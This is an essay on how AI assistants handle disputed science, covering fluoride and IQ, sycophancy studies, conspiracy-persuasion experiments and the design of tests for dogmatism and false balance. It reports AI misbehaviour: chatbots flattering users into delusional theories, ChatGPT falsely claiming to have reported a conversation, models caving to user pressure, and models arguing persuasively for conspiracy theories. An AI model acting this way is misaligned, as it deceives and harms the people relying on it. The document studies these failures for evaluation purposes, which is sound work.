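People on either side could quote the bottom row. A defender of fluoridation can say that the association disappears below 1.5, and an opponent can say that it remains in the better studies. But both intervals are very wide, so these data can't settle the question for ordinary tap water. If the first interval applied to water with 0.7 milligrams per litre, children who drank it could score anywhere from about 4 points lower to 5 points higher than children whose water had none.

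The best evidence for concern at low doses comes from studies that measured fluoride in urine. Each extra milligram per litre was associated with an IQ score 1.63 points lower, or 1.14 in the better studies, and the association persisted below 1.5 mg/L. These levels can't be treated as levels in drinking water, because urine also reflects fluoride swallowed in food and toothpaste. The studies also don't show that fluoride caused the difference in scores.

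*JAMA Pediatrics* printed two editorials with the summary that interpreted the results in very different ways, according to The Hospitalist (2025). One found no evidence of harm at the fluoride levels water systems commonly use, HealthDay's *Review Shows Inverse Link Between Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ* (2025) reports.

Newer American studies fill part of the gap. *Tracking 10,317 members of Wisconsin's high school class of 1957* (Brown, 2026) describes one that followed people to age 80. After adjusting for family background, the researchers found that those who grew up with fluoridated water had no lower IQ at 16 than the others, and no weaker thinking skills later. *Does Fluoride in Drinking Water Actually Damage Your Brain?* (Prada, 2026) reports another, in which researchers found no link between decades of exposure and poorer cognition in nearly 2,500 adults.

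The Wisconsin study could not test the effect of added fluoride in the womb, because its members were born around 1939 and no American city added fluoride to its water until 1945. HealthDay's *Study Raises New Questions About Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy* describes research on more than 2,500 American children in which higher exposure from public water before birth was associated with lower scores for *fluid cognition*, the ability to reason and solve new problems, particularly in children under seven. But the *International fluoride symposium* report describes a Spanish study in which boys whose mothers had more fluoride in their urine during pregnancy had higher IQs at four. The researchers could not confirm this in girls.

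On this evidence, harm above 1.5 milligrams per litre is reasonably well supported. Nobody has established an effect at 0.7, and any effect would probably be small, but exposure during pregnancy remains an open question.

### Three answers to the same question

Suppose an American parent asks whether fluoride in drinking water lowers children's IQ. The sentences in bold show how the answers below differ. The first answer is dogmatic.

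> No. **Fluoride in drinking water is completely safe, and scientists have debunked the idea that it affects intelligence.** **The claim comes from activists who rely on bad studies from China.** Fluoride prevents tooth decay, which is why health organisations support adding it to water.

The first bold sentence covers every dose, so it is probably wrong for some wells that Americans drink from. The second attacks the people who make the argument instead of addressing it, and leaves out the better studies. The last sentence is fair, but it answers a different question. An answer that said government scientists had proved tap water damages children's brains would be just as dogmatic.

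The second answer is falsely balanced.

> **Experts are divided over whether fluoride lowers children's IQ.** Some studies have found that it does, while others have found no effect. **Supporters of fluoridation say it is safe and prevents tooth decay, but critics say it is toxic to the brain.** It's a controversial topic, so you may want to do your own research and decide what is right for your family.

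Almost every statement here is accurate. But the experts disagree mostly about low doses, and the answer never mentions dose, so the parent can't tell whether the studies that found harm involved water like theirs. The second bold sentence reduces each side to a slogan, as the programme on potatoes did. The advice at the end leaves the parent to settle a question they asked because they couldn't answer it themselves.

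A good answer could run as follows.

> Researchers have not shown that fluoride lowers children's IQ at 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level recommended for US tap water, and any effect at that level is probably small. Above about 1.5 milligrams per litre, which occurs naturally in some places, there is moderately good evidence that children score lower. The US National Toxicology Program reached that conclusion in 2024, and said it had too little data to judge 0.7. Since then, a study of about 10,000 people in Wisconsin has found no link between growing up with fluoridated water and IQ at 16. The best remaining reason for concern is exposure during pregnancy, which the Wisconsin study could not test. A study of more than 2,500 American children linked higher exposure before birth to slightly lower scores on some tests of reasoning. Large studies that measure fluoride during pregnancy and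 test the children years later could change this answer. Your water company can tell you the level in your tap water, and a test can measure it in a private well. Above 2 milligrams per litre, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises using other water for children aged eight or under, to protect their teeth.

The opening gives a separate verdict for each dose, with a different degree of confidence in each. The dissent gets two sentences because competent researchers defend it and a pregnant reader might act on it. Those sentences give its best argument and do not quote a campaigner. The advice about testing lets the parent find out which verdict applies to them, which a general statement about the consensus could not do.

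The assistant can adapt the same verdicts for other users. If someone wants one line, it can answer, "Not as far as anyone has shown at 0.7 milligrams per litre, but probably above 1.5". A town councillor deciding whether to fluoridate the water also needs to know how much tooth decay it would prevent and what it would cost. The assistant can supply those facts, but how much possible risk to accept for healthier teeth is partly a question of values.

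The answer will also need updating. The EPA is conducting a new review of fluoride's health risks and has published the protocol, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*. If the agency reaches a different conclusion, an assistant should check whether it is based on new research, as with the CDC's page on autism.

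## Helping a user who doubts or works against the consensus

An assistant should give the same assessment of the evidence to every user who doubts or works against the consensus, but these users need different kinds of help. A parent may read a good answer about fluoride and still not believe it. Another user may hope the assistant will confirm their own theory, and a scientist may be testing an idea that most of their colleagues reject.

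### The user who doubts

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example of sycophancy in which a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The sycophantic reply mentions "various theories" and calls the question complex and still debated. The recommended reply says that the consensus strongly rejects a link and that the original study was retracted for fraud, and offers to explain why the claim fails. This reply is much better, but it gets the reason for the retraction slightly wrong. *The Lancet* retracted the 1998 paper in 2010 over false statements about how the researchers had recruited the children and about ethical approval, and the *BMJ* called it fraudulent a year later. A sceptical user who looks this up may trust the rest of the answer less.

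In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Minjong Cheon tested whether doubt makes models retreat in this way. Cheon collected 135,000 single answers on climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Some questions concerned an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own opinion. Cheon kept each question fixed and varied the user's attitude from neutral to concerned to strongly sceptical. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 but gave nearly all of them similar marks, so Cheon relied mainly on how often the answers used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge or present two sides.

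None of the models moved towards false balance. On climate, Llama used consensus phrases nearly three times as often when the user was strongly sceptical, while Qwen's use rose less and Mistral's hardly changed. Phrase counts might capture only style, so a separate judge also compared pairs of Llama's answers. It rated the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 64 per cent of pairs, against an expected 50 per cent if nothing had changed.

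These figures make Llama look more reliable than it was. On vaccines, it rebutted myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical, which is when a rebuttal matters most. In climate conversations where the user grew more sceptical over five rounds, it stated facts less firmly but rebutted myths more firmly. Its average firmness barely changed because these shifts almost cancelled out.

Cheon studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and leaves open whether the pattern holds for frontier models. It might not, judging by Mistral, whose internal activity only weakly reflected whether the user was sceptical. Mistral probably stayed steady because it hadn't detected the doubt. A more capable model would detect it and could then react in either direction.

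Frontier models differ in how easily users can change their answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim was right half the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 78 per cent of cases when it came from the user and 98 per cent when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 21 and 27 per cent. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it also ignored most of the correct claims. Training can also lead models to reject correct claims in mathematics. *Euston* (2026) points out that a model rewarded only for spotting false theorems can get a perfect score by calling every theorem false.

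A user who only asks "are you sure?" has given the model no evidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. An assistant should recheck its work when challenged, and change its answer only if it finds a mistake or the user supplies a new fact or argument.

### What changes a doubter's mind

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a model could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. About 2,190 Americans described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

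Later experiments looked at why this worked. In 2025 Esther Boissin and colleagues found that it worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the average starting rating was about 82.

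| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| The model argues against the theory with facts, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| The model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The model's answers are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants see the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The model tries to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

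The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the first five rows don't show which version is best. The version in the last row is clearly worse. In a second experiment, one message tailored to the participant's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated subject.

These results support OpenAI's rule against unrequested persuasion, because a model that only informed people changed their minds about as much as one that tried to persuade them. They also suggest that Llama's response to scepticism was poor, because asserting the consensus three times as often adds no facts.

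Suppose a user doubts the safety of the MMR vaccine because a cousin's son stopped talking two weeks after his injection. The assistant would do better to explain the timing than to repeat that scientists have found no link. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, and roughly 3 per cent later receive an autism diagnosis. If nearly all of these diagnosed children have the vaccine soon after their first birthday, and their parents first notice signs at random times over the next two years, about 2,000 families a year would notice the first signs within two weeks of the injection by coincidence. The assistant can add that the large Danish study compared vaccinated with unvaccinated children for this reason. It should not suggest that the family imagined what they saw.

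A model can also use facts to promote a false belief. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited nearly 4,000 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had models argue for or against it. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Participants thought the model that promoted the theory gave better arguments and more new information. A later correction brought their belief below where it had started.

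Instructing the models to use only accurate information reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left their arguments against the theories about as effective as before. Belief still rose because a model can mislead people by choosing true facts selectively or leaving out their context. Among newer models allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite being told to argue for them, and belief fell by 14 points as a result.

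Participants in these studies found false arguments at least as impressive as true ones, though most talked to a model only briefly, and conspiracy theories are not typical of heterodox science. Developers therefore can't use changed minds or satisfied users as a sign that an assistant was right. In a 2025 study of political persuasion with nearly 77,000 British participants, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

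### The amateur with a new theory

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. The conversation drifted to the nature of mathematics, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that ChatGPT soon told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he hadn't finished high school, ChatGPT reassured him. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reports that he spent 300 hours over 21 days in these conversations and came to believe his formula could take down the internet and power a levitation beam.

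Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT told him each time that the discovery was real. Google's Gemini finally helped him see that it wasn't (Nolan, 2025, *AI妄想症正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*, Fortune's Chinese edition). Nolan adds that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcript and found that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to have reported the conversation to the company. Brooks is now suing OpenAI (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*).

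The Online News Association's *The dangerous consequences of chatbot delusions* describes a similar case from a *Wall Street Journal* profile. ChatGPT led Jacob Irwin, a young man with autism, to believe he had made a major scientific breakthrough, and he later went to hospital with psychosis.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. A related analysis, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), found that many users had developed pseudoscientific theories. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29 per cent of their messages, compared with 15 per cent of the users' messages. These people came forward because something had gone wrong, so the figures don't show how common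 the problem is.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, on any subject. The usual cause was sycophantic agreement, and outright fabrication was rare. Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, so training on the ratings could make the problem worse.

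Mathematics gives a cleaner test because a checker can know that the user's claim is false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered 504 competition problems from 2025 so that each contained a false statement, then had models solve them. GPT-5, the best of the ten models, produced a bogus proof 29 per cent of the time. On proof problems, the rate was 22 per cent when it could solve the original version and 48 per cent when it couldn't. This suggests that models are more likely to endorse a false theorem when they understand the subject less, which is a concern for amateurs with theories at the edge of physics.

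Models were even more likely to "prove" a false theorem if the conversation suggested they had written it themselves. That resembles a long exchange in which the user and the assistant build a theory together. Telling the model to check the statement first helped a great deal in some cases, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell from 70 to 36 per cent. But the models often corrected the theorem without saying so and proved the new version, so the user would not have learned that the original was false. Newer models are much better at mathematics and probably make fewer of these mistakes.

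Brooks believed ChatGPT, but he did keep checking. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a perfectly rational user and found that a sycophantic chatbot could still make that user confident of something false. This could happen even when the chatbot could state only true things, or when the user knew it might be sycophantic. By Goldman's condition for counting experts, reassurance from a chatbot that reassures everyone is no evidence that Brooks was right, however often he asked for it.

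### Checking the theory

The assistant should instead test the theory in a way the user can follow. Suppose a user writes that gravity is a push. In the user's theory, tiny particles fly through space in all directions. The Sun blocks some of the particles that would have hit the Earth from the Sun's side, so those hitting the opposite side push the Earth towards the Sun.

If a user argues that gravity is a push from particles, the assistant should ask what the theory predicts that Newton's law doesn't. The user may answer that the push weakens with the square of the distance. The assistant should agree, but point out that Newton's law predicts the same thing. A prediction that does differ is that the particles should slow the Earth down. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so it should run into more particles in front than behind, much as a cyclist in the rain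 gets wetter in front.

The assistant should compare the theory with known results. If the drag were large, the Earth would have spiralled into the Sun, but it has been in orbit for about 4.5 billion years. The user could reduce the drag by making the particles much faster, but Henri Poincaré calculated in 1908 that their impacts would then heat the Earth to an impossible degree. The assistant should also mention that Georges-Louis Le Sage proposed this theory in the eighteenth century and that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell took it seriously enough to criticise it.

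The assistant should name the first error in the user's theory, which here is the step where the user worked out the forces as if the Earth stood still. Everything after that step depends on it, whereas a list of twenty objections would let the user argue about the weakest one. If the theory contains no numbers, the assistant should say that nobody can test it yet and help the user choose a quantity to calculate.

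Brooks could have tested his formula simply by asking a friend to encrypt a message with a secret key and then trying to read it. If the formula could break the encryption that protects the internet, he should have succeeded.

The assistant should also avoid opening with praise. Graders quoted in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) thought GPT-5 handled delusional users much better than GPT-4o, but one noticed that GPT-5 often put a short, validating statement before its correction. A user who wants to believe their theory may remember only that statement. If the user also mentions not sleeping for days or giving up a job for the theory, the assistant should encourage them to talk to a doctor or someone they trust.

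*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns that many more people have been fooled than have made real discoveries. That is a good reason to expect a mistake, but an assistant still needs to check the claim. For example, an assistant that judged the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by the tone of Alpöge's post would have dismissed it, but substituting the three points would have shown that it was right.

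### The researcher with a minority hypothesis

Some researchers think herpes viruses help cause Alzheimer's disease, though most of the field does not accept this. The evidence is mixed. In 2025, Markus Eyting and colleagues compared people in Wales born just before and just after the cut-off date for a free vaccine against shingles, which is caused by a herpes virus. The vaccine appeared to prevent about one in five new dementia diagnoses over seven years. In the same year, a trial in 120 patients with early Alzheimer's disease found that the antiviral drug valacyclovir worked no better than a placebo.

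A scientist can reasonably pursue this hypothesis without accepting it, a distinction Laudan drew in 1977. Accepting a hypothesis means treating it as true, which requires good evidence. Pursuing it means spending time and money to test it, which can make sense even for a hypothesis that is probably false, if the answer would matter and the test is affordable. An assistant can therefore help design another antiviral trial and still tell a patient not to take valacyclovir for dementia.

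In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that science does better when researchers divide their efforts, even if they all agree on which hypothesis is most likely. Suppose ten teams are studying a disease. Hypothesis A has an 80 per cent chance of being true and hypothesis B has a 20 per cent chance. Each team works on one of them and, if it is true, has a 50 per cent chance of proving it. If *n* teams work on A, the chance that somebody finds and proves the right answer is

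$$0.8\,(1-0.5^{\,n})+0.2\,(1-0.5^{\,10-n})$$

With all ten teams on A, the chance is 80 per cent. It rises to 97.5 per cent with six on A and four on B, because a tenth team on A would mostly repeat what the other nine can do. The four teams on B needn't think that B is true.

Kitcher also thought that ambition could help divide the work. Suppose the teams on the winning hypothesis share the credit equally. When all ten work on A, each can expect about 8 per cent of the credit, while a team that moved alone to B could expect 10 per cent. One team would therefore move, raising the community's chance of success to 90 per cent. A second team would expect only 7.5 per cent on B, so it would stay on A. Self-interest produces some variety in this example, but less than the community needs.

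This argument does not justify research on every rejected idea. If B had one chance in a thousand of being true, the best division would assign it no teams. Homeopaths who ask for more trials would first have to show that their theory is more likely to be true than that.

### When everyone learns the same thing

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how a community can lose this variety. In his 2007 model, doctors choose between an old treatment that they know works half the time and a new one that is actually slightly better. In each round, every doctor uses the treatment they think is better, observes the results and shares them with certain colleagues. The doctors then revise their beliefs by the rules of probability.

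Doctors learn nothing about a new treatment by using the old one. If the new treatment does badly at first by chance and every doctor hears about it, they all go back to the old one, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, doctors who heard from only two neighbours found the better treatment more often than doctors who heard from everyone, though they took longer. Some of them missed the discouraging results and kept testing the new treatment. Zollman later used stomach ulcers as an example of this problem, because most researchers stopped looking for bacteria after Palmer failed to find any.

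In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor ran the model under a wider range of conditions. They found that sharing everything did harm only when the problem was hard because there were few researchers, the studies were small and the treatments were nearly equal. Small studies are more likely to mislead. If the new treatment works 60 per cent of the time, there is a 17 per cent chance that fewer than half the patients will recover in a study of 10, but about a 2 per cent chance in a study of 100. In another 2017 model, by AnneMarie Borg and colleagues, scientists exchanged criticisms as well as results, and more connected groups did better.

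Zollman's model is therefore not a good reason for scientists to hide their results from one another. The safer lesson is that someone should keep testing a promising alternative after its first failures. AI assistants could make such testing less likely, because researchers in many laboratories now consult the same few models. If those models advised everyone to work on the most likely hypothesis, all ten of Kitcher's teams would work on A. An assistant should give the consensus when a researcher asks which hypothesis is probably true. When the researcher asks what to work on, it should also mention plausible ideas that few people are testing.

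### Testing a hypothesis without arguing for it

An assistant that will help with any hypothesis can also produce worthless papers. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven AI research agents 200 hopeless claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, and told them to run a project in support of each and write it up. Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and one used Claude Opus 4.7. The agents almost never refused, and their average time per paper ranged from 3.5 to 14 minutes.

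The best agent scored 27.4 out of 100 for "resistance". The score also rises when a paper is badly written or unconvincing, so it is not a refusal rate. The agents stuck more closely to false claims about physics, engineering and the Earth than to claims about mathematics or mysticism. This is probably because they could check the mathematics by calculation and the mystical claims did not look like science, while the physics claims came with familiar formulas and could not be quickly refuted.

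The test excluded genuine frontier hypotheses, so an agent could do well on it and still help the Alzheimer's researcher. But the instruction to *support* a claim is a problem for good hypotheses too. An agent trying to support the herpes hypothesis could analyse the data in several ways and report only the analysis that favoured it, as psychologists did before 2011. The agent should try to test the hypothesis instead.

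If a researcher wants help with an antiviral trial, the assistant should briefly explain why most of the field is unconvinced, and mention that valacyclovir failed. The researcher almost certainly knows this, so the assistant doesn't need to repeat it in every message. It can then ask what would be different this time. Perhaps the drug has to start years before symptoms appear, in which case the trial needs healthy volunteers and a long follow-up. Before the trial begins, the researcher should write down which result would count against the hypothesis and how large a benefit the trial could detect. Otherwise they could explain away any failure by saying treatment should have started even earlier.

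The assistant can also make the grant application as strong as the evidence allows. It can write that the Welsh study justifies a trial, but not that the study shows viruses cause Alzheimer's disease. If the trial finds no benefit, the assistant should put as much effort into writing up the result as it would for a positive one, because other teams need the result to decide what to test next.

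## Testing an assistant for dogmatism and false balance

Testing how an assistant handles disputed science means questioning it and grading its answers. Most people who have done this were looking for misinformation, so their tests catch false balance more readily than dogmatism.

### An audit of health answers

In February 2025 Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They published the results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Two experts in each subject graded the answers. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The graders also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. They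 found 49.6 per cent of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6 per cent rated highly problematic.

That figure counts plain errors and omissions as well as false balance, so it isn't a rate of false balance. It is also weak evidence of how current assistants answer ordinary questions. Tiller's team worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and accepts that this may have exaggerated the problem. The models are also now out of date. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, the last of which dates from November 2022 and was already old when the team tested it.

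Open questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 highly problematic answers, while closed questions produced 9. Asking which supplements are best for overall health prompts the model to name some, even if the most accurate answer is that most people need none. Other questions, such as whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon, had no settled answer to grade against.

Reports of the study disagree about Grok. BMJ Group's press release says 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58 per cent) were highly problematic. But the graders put only 49 answers from all five chatbots in that category, which would leave 20 for the other four combined. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that overall quality did not differ significantly between chatbots, which is hard to reconcile with such a wide gap. The 29 answers probably include the somewhat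 problematic ones, which would put Grok a little above the average of about 25 problematic answers per chatbot.

Tiller and colleagues also criticised the chatbots for sounding certain throughout. Yet *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* (Ticong, 2026) reports that 179 of the 250 answers included a caveat or a suggestion to consult a medical expert. Both findings can be true, because "ask your doctor" doesn't tell the user how likely the answer is to be right. A test of calibration should give no credit for that advice.

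Newer models seem to do better on at least some medical questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* graded 44 answers about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made an inaccurate or misleading statement in four of their eleven answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made none. No answer was potentially harmful. But few people spread myths about wrist injuries, so this was an easier test.

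### Newer checks

*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test at the University of Pennsylvania in October. ChatGPT recommended the vaccine, explained what each ingredient was for and said that the best evidence shows no link with autism. When asked what a parent could tell a doctor to support not vaccinating, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence on each worry.

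The testers also asked for key papers on the vaccine's health risks. ChatGPT said it would separate papers that document real adverse effects from those that later work had contradicted, but then listed none. Ross counts this as a success because ChatGPT "did not take the bait". But the vaccine has rare side effects, including seizures brought on by fever, and researchers have published papers on them. Someone testing for dogmatism would have marked the answer down, because a parent who asked for those papers and got none might reasonably suspect that the assistant was hiding something.

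An assistant can also cite poor sources for a sensible answer. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links. Of these, 23.4 per cent led to businesses selling treatments and 3.7 per cent to government and other public institutions. About a sixth of the commercial links led to clinics that offer a behavioural therapy for autism, not stem cells. The researchers think these clinics wrote pages about stem cells just to appear in searches.

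The share of commercial links ranged from 53 per cent for Meta's Llama to 0.8 per cent for Grok. Grok did best on this measure, though an earlier version gave the largest number of highly problematic answers in Tiller's audit. The two studies used different versions and questions, and they measured different things. The Simon Fraser team graded the sources rather than the answers, and a chatbot could link to a clinic while warning the user about it.

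*AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News story on Global Issues, describes how UNESCO and University College London tested language models on climate science and then argued with their correct answers. The best models got 88 to 96 per cent of textbook questions right, but even the strongest scored only 71 to 77 per cent when judging whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and later with claimed expertise and invented evidence. Every model gave way on some answers. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first objection.

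Those researchers challenged only correct answers. A model that never changed its answers would have got a perfect score, even if it would also ignore a user who had found a real mistake.

### Where the evidence is thin

Vaccines and climate change are unusual because scientists have studied them so heavily. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, argues that assistants mislead people mostly on everyday questions, such as whether magnesium helps people sleep. McNeil cites a random sample of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Of 1,567 healthcare interventions, only about one in ten had high-certainty evidence on its main outcome. The certainty was low for 34 per cent and very low for 24 per cent. McNeil thinks models learn from how much people write about a subject, which reflects its popularity more than the strength of the evidence.

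Tiller's results fit this argument. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two thirds on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. But McNeil says every question in the audit had a clear evidence-based answer, so it can't show how models behave when no clear answer exists. He doubts newer models would change the core finding, but offers no test of them. He founded Metafact, a company set up to help people judge health evidence, so he has an interest in assistants judging it badly.

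Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings* describes a comparison of 4,900 chatbot summaries with summaries by human experts. The chatbots were about five times as likely as the experts to overstate a study's findings, for example by applying a result about one group of patients to everyone. They overstated findings even more when asked to be accurate.

A Princeton team built a harder test from Cochrane's reviews. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, the team paired 9,110 questions with the conclusions that Cochrane's experts had written. An AI agent searches the web and writes its own one-paragraph conclusion, which the team compares with the experts' conclusion. The test software blocks the agent from looking up the answer. Princeton University's *SciConBench* reports that the best agent in the first round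 had a "factual F1" of 0.337 out of 1.

An F1 score combines *precision*, here the share of the agent's statements that match the experts' conclusion, with *recall*, the share of the experts' statements that the agent included:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An agent with 50 per cent precision and 25 per cent recall would score 0.333. The agent may have left out much of what the experts thought important, so a score near a third doesn't mean that two thirds of what it wrote was false. Leaving out "the trials were small and poorly run" can mislead a user who wants to know how far to trust a treatment as much as an error can.

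### Chatbot users and vaccine myths

Audits grade an assistant's answers, but developers also want to know what users believe after reading them. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 American adults in May. Of those who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35 per cent thought it was probably or definitely true that the MMR vaccine had been proven to cause autism, compared with 20 per cent of those who never used AI for health advice. The association remained after KFF controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education and political party.

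This doesn't show that chatbots spread the myth. People who already doubt vaccines may ask chatbots about them more often, perhaps because they distrust their doctors. KFF's *Poll* (2026) found that 39 per cent of adults without a health care provider they trusted believed the myth, compared with 24 per cent of those with one. That alone would probably explain only part of the 15-point gap between weekly chatbot users and non-users. Suppose 30 per cent of weekly users and 10 per cent of non-users lacked such a provider. The difference would account for about 3 of the 15 points. Social media may explain more. Belief was 37 per cent among its weekly users and 16 per cent among people who never used it for health, and many people probably use both social media and chatbots.

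The survey also didn't record what the chatbots had told anyone. Since Tiller's chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and ChatGPT answered Penn's questions about autism correctly, the chatbots' answers aren't an obvious cause. Researchers could test whether the answers affect beliefs by randomly assigning people to ask an assistant about vaccines or an unrelated topic, and measuring their beliefs before, just after and some months later.

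### Why political even-handedness is a different skill

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness that used 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as an essay in favour of the Democratic approach to health care and another in favour of the Republican one. A model then graded whether the two answers were equally engaged and thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the assistant had refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent.

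Equal treatment is a sensible goal when people disagree about values, but testing for it can reward false balance on settled questions. An assistant that argued equally well that vaccines do and don't cause autism would score highly, although a user who read only the essay claiming they do could be badly misled. An assistant that wrote one essay and declined the other would lose marks. Giving credit for acknowledging the other side can also reward false balance.

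The scores also can't detect dogmatism on both sides. An assistant that was equally overconfident about a tax cut's benefits in one essay and its harms in the other would count as even-handed. These limits are reasons not to use the score for science, but they aren't faults in the original test, because Anthropic designed it for politics and its constitution for Claude rules out false balance. The prompt pairs are still useful for scientific questions, where the grader should check that both users get the same verdict and that the verdict is right.

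### A test for both failures

A useful test needs at least three kinds of question, because an assistant can be dogmatic or falsely balanced on each.

| Kind of question | Example | A dogmatic answer | A falsely balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? | Says no, and adds that the vaccine has no side effects at all | Says that experts are still debating it |
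| Open | What makes electrons pair up in cuprate superconductors? | Names one mechanism as the established cause | Gives an idea that physicists have ruled out the same standing as the leading ones |
| Overturned | Should babies at high risk of allergy avoid peanuts? | Repeats the advice from 2000 as fact | Presents the old and new advice as equally well supported |

The open questions should include some that hardly anyone has studied, where the right answer is that little evidence exists. The overturned ones test whether an assistant's knowledge is up to date. Claude's was out of date when it denied that anyone had refuted the Jacobian conjecture.

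For each question, specialists should write an answer key that states the exact claim, the range of confidence the evidence allows, and any fact the answer must contain, such as the dose for fluoride. They should date the key and revise it when the evidence changes. Counting papers is a poor substitute for their judgment. A writer at McGill University found that Consensus, an AI tool that summarizes published studies, ignored the studies' quality and called functional medicine, a branch of alternative medicine, "promising". On open questions, competent defenders of rival views should review the key before anyone uses it.

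Testers should use paired prompts, asking each question as a believer, a doubter and someone with no stated opinion. The campaign group Global Witness tried something similar on climate change in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025). Its researchers posed as different kinds of user, and Grok gave false information in line with what the user seemed to believe, according to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025). An assistant fails the test if its confidence in the claim changes with the user's attitude, though it may answer a doubter's particular objections.

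The test should run for several turns. After the assistant's first answer, the tester should object in four ways, each in a separate conversation: simply disagreeing, claiming to be an expert, citing an invented study, and citing a real study that bears on the question. Only the real study gives the assistant a reason to reconsider. Some conversations should also start with a wrong answer that the tester has written as the assistant's, so that the test penalizes stubbornness as much as compliance.

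Graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, since someone who expects Grok to be contrarian may read a fair sentence as sly. Besides removing the model's name, an editor could put all the answers into one format in case the model's style gives it away. Hiding the user's attitude from the graders also helps. One person can record the verdict and confidence in each answer, and another can compare them with the key. If a language model does some of the grading, people should check a sample of its marks, because in Cheon's study of sceptical users the model grader gave nearly every answer a similar score.

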